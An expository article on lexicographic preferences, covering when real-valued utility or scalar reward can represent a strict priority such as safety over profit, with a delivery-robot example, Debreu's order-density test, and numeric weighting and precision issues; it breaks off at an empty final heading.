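# Lexicographic preferences, real-valued utility and scalar reward

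## Strict priorities and what it means to represent them by numbers

A lexicographic preference ranks options by one criterion and turns to a second only when the options tie exactly on the first. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only among words that share the first. The first criterion has strict priority, so no gain on the second can make up for any loss on the first. Someone who gives safety strict priority over profit, for example, would not accept even the smallest loss of safety for any amount of profit.

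Economists and computer scientists mostly assign each option a single number, called utility or reward, and look for the option with the highest number. Two papers in *Decision Processes* (1954) did most to frame the question of whether such numbers can represent a strict priority. In one, the economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which a ranking has a numerical utility. The standard example of a ranking that has none is the lexicographic ordering of the points of a plane. In the other, Melvin Hausner studied utility under risk without one of the usual axioms and arrived at vectors instead of single numbers. Suppes (1955), who reviewed the book, thought it uneven but counted Hausner's article among the definitive ones.

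### Rankings and utility without risk

A preference relation is a ranking of options that specifies, for each pair, which option is at least as good as the other. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce it as a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. She does not report how much better one option is than another. In symbols, x ≻ y means that x is strictly better than y, x ~ y that the two are equally good, and x ≽ y that x is at least as good as y. The answers must be complete, so that every pair gets an answer, and transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

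People often fail the second condition. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 such questions about nine holiday packages to about 1,300 respondents, and only 15% gave answers that never violated transitivity. Many of the consistent answers fitted a simple rule, such as looking only at the price, or choosing by city and using food quality to break ties. Choosing by city and then food quality is a lexicographic preference, and it may well be easier to follow consistently than a rule that weighs everything at once.

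A lexicographic preference ≽ combines two rankings of the same options, ≽₁ for the criterion with priority and ≽₂ for the other. It has x ≽ y if x ≻₁ y, or if x ~₁ y and x ≽₂ y. It is complete because both rankings are. It is also transitive. If x beats y on the first criterion and y is at least as good as z overall, then y is no worse than z on the first criterion, so x beats z on that criterion too. The remaining cases are similar. A strict priority is therefore a coherent ranking, and any difficulty in expressing it by numbers has another source.

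A real-valued utility is a function u that gives each option one real number, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The person need not have this function in mind, as long as it reproduces her ranking. When there is no risk, only the order of the numbers matters. For example, the ranking a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d can be represented by the values 5, −1, −1 and −17, or by 3, 2, 2 and 1. The gap of 16 between c and d in the first list is meaningless, because the ranking contains no information about gaps. Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function, such as doubling or cubing it, represents the same ranking.

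Every preference relation on a finite set has such a utility. We can construct one by assigning 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on. This also works for lexicographic preferences. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and a visitor wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, far to the left. The procedure numbers the seats from 1 (front row, far right) to 2,000 (back row, far left), which reproduces her ranking exactly. When the criteria vary continuously, as in Debreu's example, lexicographic preferences may have no such utility.

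### The delivery robot

A delivery robot's run ends in one of three ways: it injures someone, it stays idle, or it delivers its parcel. Its designers prefer delivery to idleness, but avoiding injury takes strict priority. When outcomes are certain, the ranking is delivery ≻ idle ≻ injury, and the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent it.

A real robot's actions usually lead to each outcome only with some probability, so its designers have to decide what "strictly first" means for such lotteries. Here it means that the lottery with the lower probability of injury is always better, and that the higher probability of delivery decides only when the probabilities of injury are equal. This rule is milder than pessimism, since the pessimist Osborne and Rubinstein describe judges a lottery by its worst possible outcome and so considers a one-in-a-million chance of injury as bad as a certain injury. The robot's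 designers do distinguish between those two, but they won't accept any increase in the probability of injury to make delivery more likely.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If p and q are lotteries and α is a probability, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that results from tossing a biased coin and then playing p with probability α and q otherwise. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put four axioms on the ranking of lotteries, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state in roughly this form:

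- Completeness: for all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p. Any two lotteries are comparable.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not change which side is better.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, there is some α between 0 and 1 (inclusive) with αp + (1 − α)r ~ q. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

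Some authors replace continuity with the Archimedean axiom: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then p with a small enough chance of r mixed in is still better than q, and r with a small enough chance of p mixed in is still worse than q. Either axiom, together with the other three, gives the same theorem.

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p, the sum Σ p(o)u(o) over all outcomes o, is at least that of q. The other functions that represent the ranking in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive.

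Under risk, the numbers represent more than the order of the outcomes. Giving injury, idleness and delivery the values 0, 1, 2 or the values 0, 1, 10 produces the same ranking of sure outcomes. But an even chance of injury or delivery has expected utility 1 under the first assignment, so the robot is indifferent between the gamble and idleness. Under the second, the gamble has expected utility 5, so the robot strongly prefers it.

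The proof for finitely many outcomes starts by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Continuity implies that each outcome z in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the utility of z is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence allows every outcome in a lottery to be replaced by its matching gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between best and worst, in which the probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that, of two such gambles, the one with the higher probability of the best outcome is better, so lotteries are ranked by expected utility.

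This construction fails for the robot at the first step. Delivery is the best outcome and injury the worst, so we need a gamble, with probability α of delivery and 1 − α of injury, that is exactly as good as idleness. At α = 1 the gamble is a sure delivery, which is better than idleness. At any α below 1 it carries some chance of injury, which makes it worse. No α gives a tie, so continuity fails and no expected utility represents the ranking. The Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues produces the same failure, because it ranks any lottery with a positive chance of one critically unsafe outcome below every safe lottery.

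The robot's strict priority violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms of expected utility theory. It satisfies independence because mixing the same lottery into both options shrinks the gaps in injury and delivery probability by the same factor and leaves ties as ties, so the ranking stays the same. People tend to violate independence instead. Of 7,932 students who answered two questions set by Osborne and Rubinstein, 44% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but also preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. These choices violate independence, a pattern known as the Allais paradox, because the first pair of lotteries is the second pair with a three-quarters chance of nothing mixed into both.

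The robot differs from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser only in how it combines its two criteria. Each criterion alone is an expected utility. The probability of avoiding injury is the expected value of a function that assigns 0 to injury and 1 to the other two outcomes, and the probability of delivery is the expected value of a function that assigns 1 to delivery and 0 to the others. The rule for combining these probabilities cannot be represented by a single number, so Hausner kept both numbers and compared them in order.

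### Policies and scalar reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns from a numerical signal, adds time and an environment. Its usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. A scalar reward R(s, a) is one real number that the agent receives at each step for taking action a in state s. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the runs that π produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. The reward hypothesis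 is the view that all goals can take this form, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's three dogmas.

In a very small MDP, the robot makes one decision and then the run ends. It can wait, take a long way round, or take a shortcut through a crowd. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, idleness earns 0, and an injury carries a penalty of either 10 or 100.

| Action | Chance of injury | Chance of delivery | Place in the strict ranking | Expected reward, penalty 10 | Expected reward, penalty 100 |
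|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

### Four things that numbers can reproduce

Whether a penalty of 10 "represents" the priority on injury depends on which features of the preferences the numbers must preserve. When there is no risk, the weakest requirement is that the numbers rank outcomes in the same order as the preferences do. Both penalties meet this requirement, as would any numbers in the right order.

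It is much more demanding to require that the numbers rank all lotteries over the three outcomes as the strict priority does. No penalty can do this, because the strict priority violates continuity. With a penalty of 100, a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury with a delivery otherwise still ranks above staying idle. A larger penalty only lowers the probability of injury below which attempting the delivery ranks higher.

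One can also require a reward to give the same ranking of all policies in a given environment. This can be easier, because an environment may offer only some of the conceivable lotteries. If the shortcut were closed, no policy could cause an injury, and a reward for deliveries alone would rank every policy correctly. With the shortcut open, a penalty of 100 puts the three actions in the right order but misranks some policies that randomise between them. A policy that takes the shortcut once in a thousand runs and the long way otherwise has an expected reward of about 0.899, far above the 0 for waiting, although the strict ranking places it below waiting because it risks injury. Any reward that puts the long way above waiting has the same problem, because it also puts above waiting a policy that takes the shortcut rarely enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate,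 2024) proves for MDPs in general that, apart from degenerate cases, no scalar reward of the kind defined above yields the lexicographic ranking of policies.

The last demand is only that the best policy in one environment stay the same. Here a penalty of 10 is enough because the long way ranks first, even though the shortcut wrongly ranks above waiting. This demand is almost trivial to meet if the desired policy is already known and deterministic. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This construction can make any deterministic policy optimal, sensible or not, so the existence of such a reward reveals very little about the values behind the policy.

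Researchers who want more than this usually require the reward to rank policies correctly. Training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, as Skalse and Abate point out, so the reward also has to correctly order the imperfect policies that training might produce. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, divide tasks differently, into a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours and a partial ordering of whole trajectories. For each type, they find tasks that no reward of the usual kind captures.

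A reward that matches the designers' ranking only on the best policy can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose the crowd thins out, so that the shortcut now leads to injury in one run in a thousand and to delivery in all the others. With a penalty of 10, the shortcut's expected reward rises to 0.989, which beats the long way's 0.90, so the robot takes the shortcut. The designers' priority has not changed, and they still rank the long way first.

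## Testing whether a real-valued utility exists when there is no risk

Every preference relation on a finite set has a utility, but one on an infinite set may not. Debreu's example is the lexicographic order on the plane, where the options are pairs of real numbers (x, y) and x has strict priority over y. Here x could be the safety of a machine and y its profit, both on continuous scales.

### Why the lexicographic order on the plane has no utility

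The proof depends on the difference between two sizes of infinity. A set is countable if we can arrange its members in a sequence that eventually reaches every one of them. The whole numbers are countable, and so are the rational numbers (fractions), because we can start with those with small numerators and denominators and work upwards. The real numbers are uncountable. Georg Cantor showed that any sequence of real numbers leaves some out, because we can construct a decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on.

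Now suppose that some utility u did represent the lexicographic order. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, derives a contradiction in essentially these steps:

1. For every x, the pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). Each x therefore has its own interval of numbers, running from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1).
2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so u(x′, 0) > u(x, 1). The interval for x′ lies entirely above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
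3. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, so we can pick one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of x have different rational numbers.
4. There would then be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers. But the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers are not, so u cannot exist.

We can also show the problem by counting how many such intervals fit on the number line. We can rescale u with an increasing transformation so that all its values lie between 0 and 1. At most ten non-overlapping intervals can then have a length of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a length of 1/100 or more, and so on. Listing the intervals by length reaches all of them, so only countably many can fit, but the lexicographic order requires one for every real number, which is uncountably many.

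### What the proof does not depend on

Cantor discovered that the plane and the line have equally many points, so there are enough real numbers to give every point of the plane its own. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, finds textbooks that wrongly attribute the lack of a utility for lexicographic preferences to a shortage of numbers. Some reasonable-looking rankings of the plane even have a utility although no two points tie.

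Mandler constructs such rankings from yes/no questions of the form "is x at least r?" and "is y at least r?", where r is a rational number. There are countably many of these questions, so we can arrange them all in one sequence that mixes the two kinds. To compare two points, we find the first question where their answers differ and rank the point with the "yes" higher. For example, if the sequence starts with "is x at least 0?" and "is y at least 0?", then (1, 5) ranks above (2, −5), although its x is lower. Any two different points have different answers to at least one question, because there is a rational number between their values in any coordinate where they differ.

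This ranking has a utility, which is the sum of 1/3 if the answer to the first question is yes, 1/9 if the answer to the second is yes, 1/27 for the third, and so on. A "yes" at the first difference outweighs all the later terms, since together they come to at most half of it. The utility gives every point a different number, and a higher x or a higher y always raises it. The lexicographic order therefore lacks a utility for a more specific reason, which is that it requires the intervals from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1) to be disjoint for different values of x, whereas in Mandler's ranking they can overlap.

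The four steps do not require u to be continuous, so they rule out every function, including discontinuous ones.

A third misreading is about the continuity of the preference itself. A preference relation is continuous if x ≽ y whenever xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n. This condition is about options that are close to each other, unlike the continuity axiom for lotteries, which is about mixtures. The lexicographic order on the plane violates this condition. The point (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1) for every n, but these points approach (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

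This violation proves only that the order has no *continuous* utility, because, as Dean shows, a continuous utility always implies a continuous preference. It does not rule out a discontinuous utility, since some discontinuous preferences have one. For example, someone who cares only whether a number is positive finds 1/n exactly as good as 1 for every n, but finds the limit 0 worse. Her preference is therefore discontinuous, but it has a utility that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others.

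### The exact test

Neither the number of options nor discontinuity determines whether a real-valued utility exists, so we need a different condition. A set D of options is order-dense if, whenever x ≻ y, some member d of D satisfies x ≽ d ≽ y. In other words, for any two options that are not equally good, some member of D lies between them or ties with one of them. For example, the rational numbers are order-dense in the real line with its usual order.

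A preference relation has a real-valued utility if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. Lexicographic preferences on the plane fail this test. For every real number x, (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so an order-dense subset must contain one of these two options or an option between them. That option has first coordinate x, so the subset contains a different option for every real number and is uncountable.

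To see why a countable order-dense subset is enough, list its members as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Mandler gives an option a score of 2 on a reference option if it is better, 1 if it is equally good, and 0 if it is worse. We can add these scores with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite:

u(x) = ½ · (score of x on d₁) + ¼ · (score of x on d₂) + ⅛ · (score of x on d₃) + …

If x ≻ y, then x scores at least as high as y on every reference option, and strictly higher on the one that lies between them or ties with one of them. So u(x) > u(y). Equally good options have the same scores and the same utility.

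Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the converse by building the reference options from a given utility u. For every pair of rational numbers r < s, he chooses one option whose utility lies between r and s, if there is one. This gives countably many reference options, which separate any two options that have a third strictly between them. The remaining pairs are neighbours, where x ≻ y and no option ranks strictly between. The intervals between their utilities do not overlap, so there are only countably many intervals, by the same counting argument as before. Adding one option from each side of every such interval completes the set.

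The result predates its use in economics. Mandler traces it to Cantor's work of 1895 and finds it stated explicitly by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and by Debreu in 1954. Debreu credited the definition of order-density used here to the statistician Leonard Savage. Fishburn regrets that the condition has no simple intuitive interpretation. It is hard to say what a person would have to be like for her preferences to have a countable order-dense subset, and people cannot easily tell by introspection whether theirs do.

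### Continuous preferences and Debreu's repair

Debreu's existence theorem gives a condition that is easier to recognise. It implies that every continuous preference relation on a convex set of points in n-dimensional space has a continuous utility function. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) Most preferences in textbooks on consumer choice satisfy this condition, which is one reason economists can usually take a utility function for granted.

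Dean gives a short proof that a utility exists. Suppose that x ≻ y and that no option ranks strictly between them. Take the midpoint of the segment from x to y. It must be at least as good as x or at most as good as y, so let it replace x in the first case and y in the second. Repeating this halves the segment each time, and its endpoints approach a common point z. Every endpoint on the x side is at least as good as x, so by continuity z ≽ x. In the same way, y ≽ z. So y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y. There must therefore be an option strictly between x and y, and by continuity all options close enough to it are also between them. If the options fill the whole space, these include one with rational coordinates. The points with rational coordinates therefore form a countable order-dense set.

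The proof needs a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every option. Spaces that have such a set are called separable. Continuity alone does not guarantee a utility without this property, since Arias de Reyna, Estévez Toranzo and Hervés Beloso (1993), in *On non representable preferences*, prove that every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference that no utility represents. (A metric space is any set with a well-behaved measure of distance.)

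In 1964, Debreu corrected an error in his 1954 argument, in the step from a utility to a continuous utility. The impossibility result for the plane and the order-density test do not require continuity, so both hold without the correction.

A utility can jump where the ranking does not. Suppose someone prefers larger real numbers, and we represent this by u(x) = x for negative x and u(x) = x + 1 for all other x. The values leave out every number from 0 up to but not including 1, although her preferences don't change abruptly at 0. Here we can close the gap by subtracting 1 from the upper part. But a utility may have infinitely many such gaps, perhaps one at every rational number, and we have to remove them all together without giving the same number to two options she ranks differently.

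Debreu's Gap Lemma shows that this is always possible. As Fishburn states it, any preference that has a utility has one whose gaps are all open intervals, so the numbers at both ends of each gap are the utilities of actual options. These gaps are harmless because they occur only between neighbours in the ranking. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, notes that the usual proof that a utility exists uses a theorem of Cantor about ordered sets, whereas the usual proof of continuity uses Debreu's lemma, a result in real analysis.

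Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, describes most of the 1964 paper as a proof that any preference with a utility has a continuous one. "Continuous" here refers to closeness in the ranking, not to ordinary distance, so the result is consistent with the example of the person who cares only about whether a number is positive. That person's ranking has only two ranks, with 0 in the lower and every 1/n in the upper, so 0 is not close to 1/n for any n. The person's utility is continuous in this sense even though it jumps at 0 on the ordinary number line.

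### Which pairs of criteria pass the test

We apply the test to lexicographic preferences over different kinds of criteria. In the table, the higher-priority criterion comes first, and every combination of values is available.

| Higher criterion × lower criterion | Countable order-dense subset | Utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Real × real | None | No |
| Real × {0, 1} | None | No |
| {0, 1} × real | Pairs with a rational second value | Yes |
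| Whole number × real | Pairs with a rational second value | Yes |
| Rational × real | Pairs with a rational second value | Yes |

Like the plane, Real × {0, 1} has no real-valued utility, because the four-step proof used only the values 0 and 1 of the lower criterion. Knoblauch reaches the same conclusion with the order-density test. Nothing ranks strictly between (x, 1) and (x, 0), so the reference set must contain one of the two for every x.

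When the higher criterion has countably many levels, the pairs (p, r), where p is a level and r is a rational number, can serve as reference options. Suppose that (p, s) is better than (q, t). If p = q, then s is greater than t, and (p, r) lies between the two options for any rational r between t and s. If p is greater than q, then (p, r) lies between them for any rational r below s. The set of these pairs is countable because there are countably many levels and countably many rationals.

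As the table shows, whether a utility exists can depend on which criterion has priority. Suppose a company grades machines as certified or uncertified and also measures their profit on a continuous scale. The ranking has a real-valued utility if certification has strict priority, but not if profit has strict priority and certification only breaks ties.

Rational × real, where the higher criterion takes rational values and the lower takes real values, is perhaps the most surprising case. It has a utility even though there are infinitely many levels between any two levels of the higher criterion and the preference is discontinuous. The discontinuity has the same cause as on the plane: (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1) for every positive whole number n, but the limit (0, 0) is worse. The weights in the utility are less obvious than when the higher criterion takes whole-number values. For that case,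 Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, squeezes the lower criterion into a range of length 1.

Zheng also proves a general rule for any number of criteria, each with infinitely many real values. A lexicographic preference over all their combinations has a utility if and only if every criterion except the last has countably many values. The last can be continuous because no later criterion needs its own range of utilities for each of its values. The rule also holds for criteria with finitely many values, as long as each has at least two. A criterion with only one value never breaks a tie, so real × {0} is ordered like the real line and has a utility, even though its first criterion has uncountably many values.

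A higher criterion therefore rules out a utility when it has uncountably many levels at which the lower one still matters. If safety is continuous but machines of equal safety differ in profit only when their safety score is a whole number, profit matters at only countably many levels, and a utility exists. Similarly, a safety score that engineers record to a fixed number of decimals has countably many possible values, so strict priority for the recorded score has a utility even if strict priority for the exact quantity does not. The delivery robot's ranking of lotteries has no utility, because the probability of injury varies continuously.

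A real-valued utility can fail to exist even when the options lie on a line. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their absolute value and, where these are equal, puts the positive number above the negative one. This is essentially the lexicographic order on real × {0, 1}, with size as the higher criterion and sign as the lower. Each positive x is immediately above −x, so there are uncountably many pairs of neighbours and no utility can exist. A finance textbook claimed that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function. Varma (1989) corrects this claim in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, using the fact that there may be no utility function even with a single good.

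### Chipman's lists of utilities

The economist John Chipman concluded from such failures that economists should stop requiring utility to be a single number. According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he held that utility is by nature a vector whose entries we compare in order, and that this is easier to understand than real-valued utility. For the lexicographic order on the plane, the vector is (x, y). Chipman also argued that insisting on a real-valued utility commits economists to assuming a countable order-dense subset, although countability has no intuitive appeal as an economic assumption.

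Chipman showed that every preference relation has an ordered list of utilities that represents it in this way. For each option z, define a utility that is 1 for options at least as good as z and 0 for all others. If x ≻ y, the utility for z = x is 1 for x and 0 for y, and none of the utilities is higher for y than for x. We then arrange all the utilities in a list and compare two options by the first utility on which they differ.

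With uncountably many options, this list may be too long for an ordinary infinite sequence, which has length ω. A transfinite list continues after all the terms of such a sequence. For example, two sequences placed one after the other have length ω·2, and much longer lists exist. The list must be well-ordered, which means that any nonempty collection of positions in it has an earliest one. Otherwise there might be no first criterion that separates x from y. The well-ordering theorem guarantees that the criteria can always be arranged this way, but it gives no method for finding the arrangement.

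A list with one criterion for every option barely summarizes the ranking, so Mandler studies how short the list can be. He allows only yes/no criteria, because a single criterion with unlimited levels could be the whole ranking. For a ranking with n levels, the shortest list has log₂ n criteria, rounded up. The cinema visitor could rank her 2,000 seats with 11 criteria, one for each binary digit of the seat's number. If a preference has infinitely many levels and a utility, the shortest list has length ω. This makes sense because a real number is a sequence of digits, and we compare two numbers between 0 and 1 by the first digit in which they differ, so comparing options by an ordinary utility is also lexicographic in this respect.

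The lexicographic order on the plane needs two such sequences. The first contains the questions "is x at least r?" for every rational r, and the second contains the same questions about y. For n real criteria, a length of ω·n is enough. Mandler considers this concise, given that it distinguishes uncountably many options, and concludes that the existence of a utility is a poor measure of how simple a preference is.

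These are the same questions as in Mandler's ranking of the plane without ties. The ranking has a utility when we mix them into one sequence, but putting all the questions about x before the first question about y gives the lexicographic order, which has none. A person working through the single sequence finds a difference between any two distinct points after finitely many questions. But if the questions about safety all come before those about profit, she would have to answer infinitely many of them for two equally safe machines before she could compare their profit. Mandler therefore doubts that lists longer than ω can describe how people decide. The lower criterion in a strict priority matters only after an exact tie, and no finite number of these questions can establish an exact tie on a continuous scale.

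Some preferences require even longer lists. The ordering ω₁ from set theory has uncountably many members, but each has only countably many others below it. Suppose someone's options form this ordering and she prefers higher ones. If her first criterion puts an option z on its better side, it must also put everything above z there, so at most countably many options are on the worse side. The same is true of each later criterion when we apply it to the options that still tie at the top. After countably many criteria, only countably many options have dropped out, and uncountably many still tie. A countable list of yes/no criteria therefore can't represent her preferences, and neither can a countable list of utilities, since we could replace each utility with a sequence of yes/no criteria and the list would still be countable.

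### A classification of rankings without a utility

The lexicographic plane and ω₁ lack a utility for different reasons. In *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference relations*, Beardon, Candeal and colleagues (2002) prove that a preference relation has no utility if and only if it belongs to at least one of four classes. "Long" rankings contain a copy of ω₁ or its reverse. "Planar" rankings contain a copy of a subset of the lexicographic plane that itself has no utility, such as real × {0, 1}. "Aronszajn-like" rankings contain an uncountable set of options with no uncountable subset that has a utility or is ordered like ω₁ or its reverse. In "Souslin" rankings, every collection of non-overlapping open intervals is countable, but no countable set of options has a member in every non-empty open interval. The standard axioms of set theory do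 not determine whether Souslin rankings exist. Both rankings in the table that have no utility are planar, as is any ranking that gives one criterion strict priority over another when the two vary independently over the real numbers.

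## Building a single score when the higher priorities come in steps

When every criterion except the last takes separate values, such as whole numbers in a known range, we can write down an explicit utility using the same method as decimal notation. In the number 472, one more hundred outweighs any change in the tens and units, which add up to at most 99.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose every criterion takes whole-number values from 0 to a known maximum. We give the lowest-priority criterion a weight of 1 and work upwards. Each criterion's weight must exceed the largest total that the criteria below it can contribute.

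Take three criteria that run from 0 to 99. The lowest contributes at most 99, so a weight of 100 is enough for the middle one. Together these two contribute at most 99 × 100 + 99 = 9,999, so a weight of 10,000 is enough for the top one:

score = 10,000 · (top) + 100 · (middle) + (lowest)

An option with the values (12, 7, 45) scores 120,745, which is the three values written one after another with two digits each. It beats (11, 99, 99), which scores 119,999.

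This works because, on the first criterion where two options differ, the better option is ahead by at least one whole step. That step adds the criterion's full weight to its score, and the lower criteria together can offset only part of that weight. Smaller weights fail if every combination of values can occur. For example, with a middle weight of 99, (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 99) would tie, although the first should win.

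The criteria can have different ranges. If we number the cinema's 40 rows from 0 to 39 and the 50 places in each row from 0 to 49, the score 50 · (row) + (place) runs from 0 to 1,999 and ranks the seats as the visitor does.

In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) use the same construction for robot plans whose costs are whole numbers. If no cost exceeds M, the first of N costs gets the weight (M + 1)ᴺ⁻¹, the second (M + 1)ᴺ⁻², and so on down to 1, and the plan with the lowest weighted sum is best. With three costs and M = 99, the weights are again 10,000, 100 and 1.

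Much smaller weights can still lead to the best option. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes powers of a "sufficiently large" number B as the standard weights, but uses B = 2 in its tests. These weights produced a lexicographically best schedule in the test instances that the solver finished in time. But with B = 2, three units of one criterion outweigh one unit of the criterion above it, so the sum can rank the other schedules incorrectly.

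### Squashing an unbounded lowest criterion

If the lowest criterion is a real number without limits, such as profit, no finite weight on the criterion above it is large enough. But only the order of the profits matters here, so we can squash them into a short interval with any strictly increasing function. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, use

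s(y) = eʸ / (1 + eʸ) − ½,

which always lies strictly between −½ and ½. Any two of its values differ by less than 1. If the higher criterion is a whole number n, the score n + s(y) therefore ranks the options correctly. A machine with certification level 3 scores above 2.5 however large its losses, and one with level 2 scores below 2.5 however large its profit.

The squashing distorts distances badly. Raising y from 1 to 2 adds about 0.15 to the score, while raising it from 10 to a million adds less than 0.0001. This distortion is harmless as long as the choices involve no risk.

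A similar construction works when the higher criterion takes rational values, even though there is then no smallest step between them. Shi and colleagues arrange the rational numbers in a sequence and assign the k-th one a positive width μₖ, such that all the widths add up to less than 1. We could use μₖ = 1/3ᵏ, for example, which adds up to ½. The score of a pair (xₖ, y) is then

(sum of the widths of all rational numbers below xₖ) + ½μₖ + μₖ · s(y).

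Each rational number gets its own interval, and the squashed lower criterion determines where the score falls within it. The widths have no positive lower bound, but the construction only requires each width to be positive. The weight on s(y) depends on the value of the higher criterion, so the score is not a weighted sum with fixed weights.

### How the construction fails as the steps shrink

Let d be the smallest step of the top criterion, and let R be the difference between the most and the least that the lower criteria can contribute to the score. One step has to outweigh this range, so the top criterion's weight w must satisfy w · d > R, or w > R/d.

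Suppose the lower criteria contribute between 0 and 99 to the score. If engineers record safety in whole numbers, its weight must exceed 99. If they record it to two decimals, the weight must exceed 9,900, and with four decimals, 990,000. A continuous safety score has no smallest step, so no weight is large enough. Compressing the lower criteria into a smaller range doesn't help, because any range above zero can still outweigh a small enough difference in safety.

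A fixed weight on a continuous criterion therefore sets an exchange rate. With a weight of 10,000 on safety, a safety lead of 0.005 adds 50 points to the score, so 51 points of profit outweigh it.

For any two options, some weight ranks them correctly. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any number of criteria. As the ratio of each weight to the weight on the next-higher priority approaches zero, the weighted sum eventually ranks any given pair as the lexicographic order does. How small the ratios must be depends on the pair, and in general no finite weights work for all pairs.

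Very large weights also make optimisation numerically unstable, because the slopes of the different criteria then differ enormously. Penlington and colleagues therefore start with moderate weights and let them grow apart while the optimiser runs. In a toy problem with two criteria and 10,000 random starting points, the result depended heavily on how fast the weights diverged. The optimiser reached the lexicographic optimum from only 2.5% of the points when the relative weight of the top criterion grew by 10% per step, but from all of them when it grew with the fourth root of the number of steps. Under the fast schedule, the lower criterion lost its influence before it could guide the search to the right region. The general guarantee is weaker, covering only convergence to points where small changes no longer improve the top criterion.

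Finding the best option can be easier than ranking all of them, even when the criteria are continuous. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) uses the fact that in a linear program, where the objectives and constraints are linear, a large enough finite weight yields the lexicographic optimum. We only need to compare the corners of the feasible region, and there are finitely many, so the top criterion has a smallest step among them.

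### How stored numbers run out of precision

A computer may round a score even when the formula for it is correct. The usual 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992). If each criterion runs from 0 to 99, the highest score with seven criteria has 14 digits and is below this limit, but the highest score with eight has 16 digits and exceeds it.

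Rounding affects the lowest criterion first. The values (90, 7, 19, 92, 54, 74, 9, 92) give a score of exactly 2⁵³. Raising the last value to 93 should raise the score by 1, but the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, so the two options tie.

The 32-bit floating-point format, common in machine learning, represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. A score combining four criteria, each ranging from 0 to 99, can exceed this limit. The standard 16-bit format is exact only up to 2,048, which is too low for even two such criteria.

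Squashing has a similar limit. In 64-bit arithmetic, eʸ / (1 + eʸ) rounds to exactly 1 once y is above about 37, so profits of 40 and 50 get the same score. Dividing profits by a constant before squashing raises the limit, but it also brings nearby profits closer together, so rounding may give them the same score.

One remedy is to use whole numbers of unlimited length, which many programming languages provide. Another is to avoid handling the weights directly. *Solving Linux Upgradeability Problems Using Boolean Optimization* (2010) describes a solver that chooses software packages this way. It optimises the highest priority first, fixes the result as a constraint and then moves to the next priority.

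### Tolerances in robot motion planning

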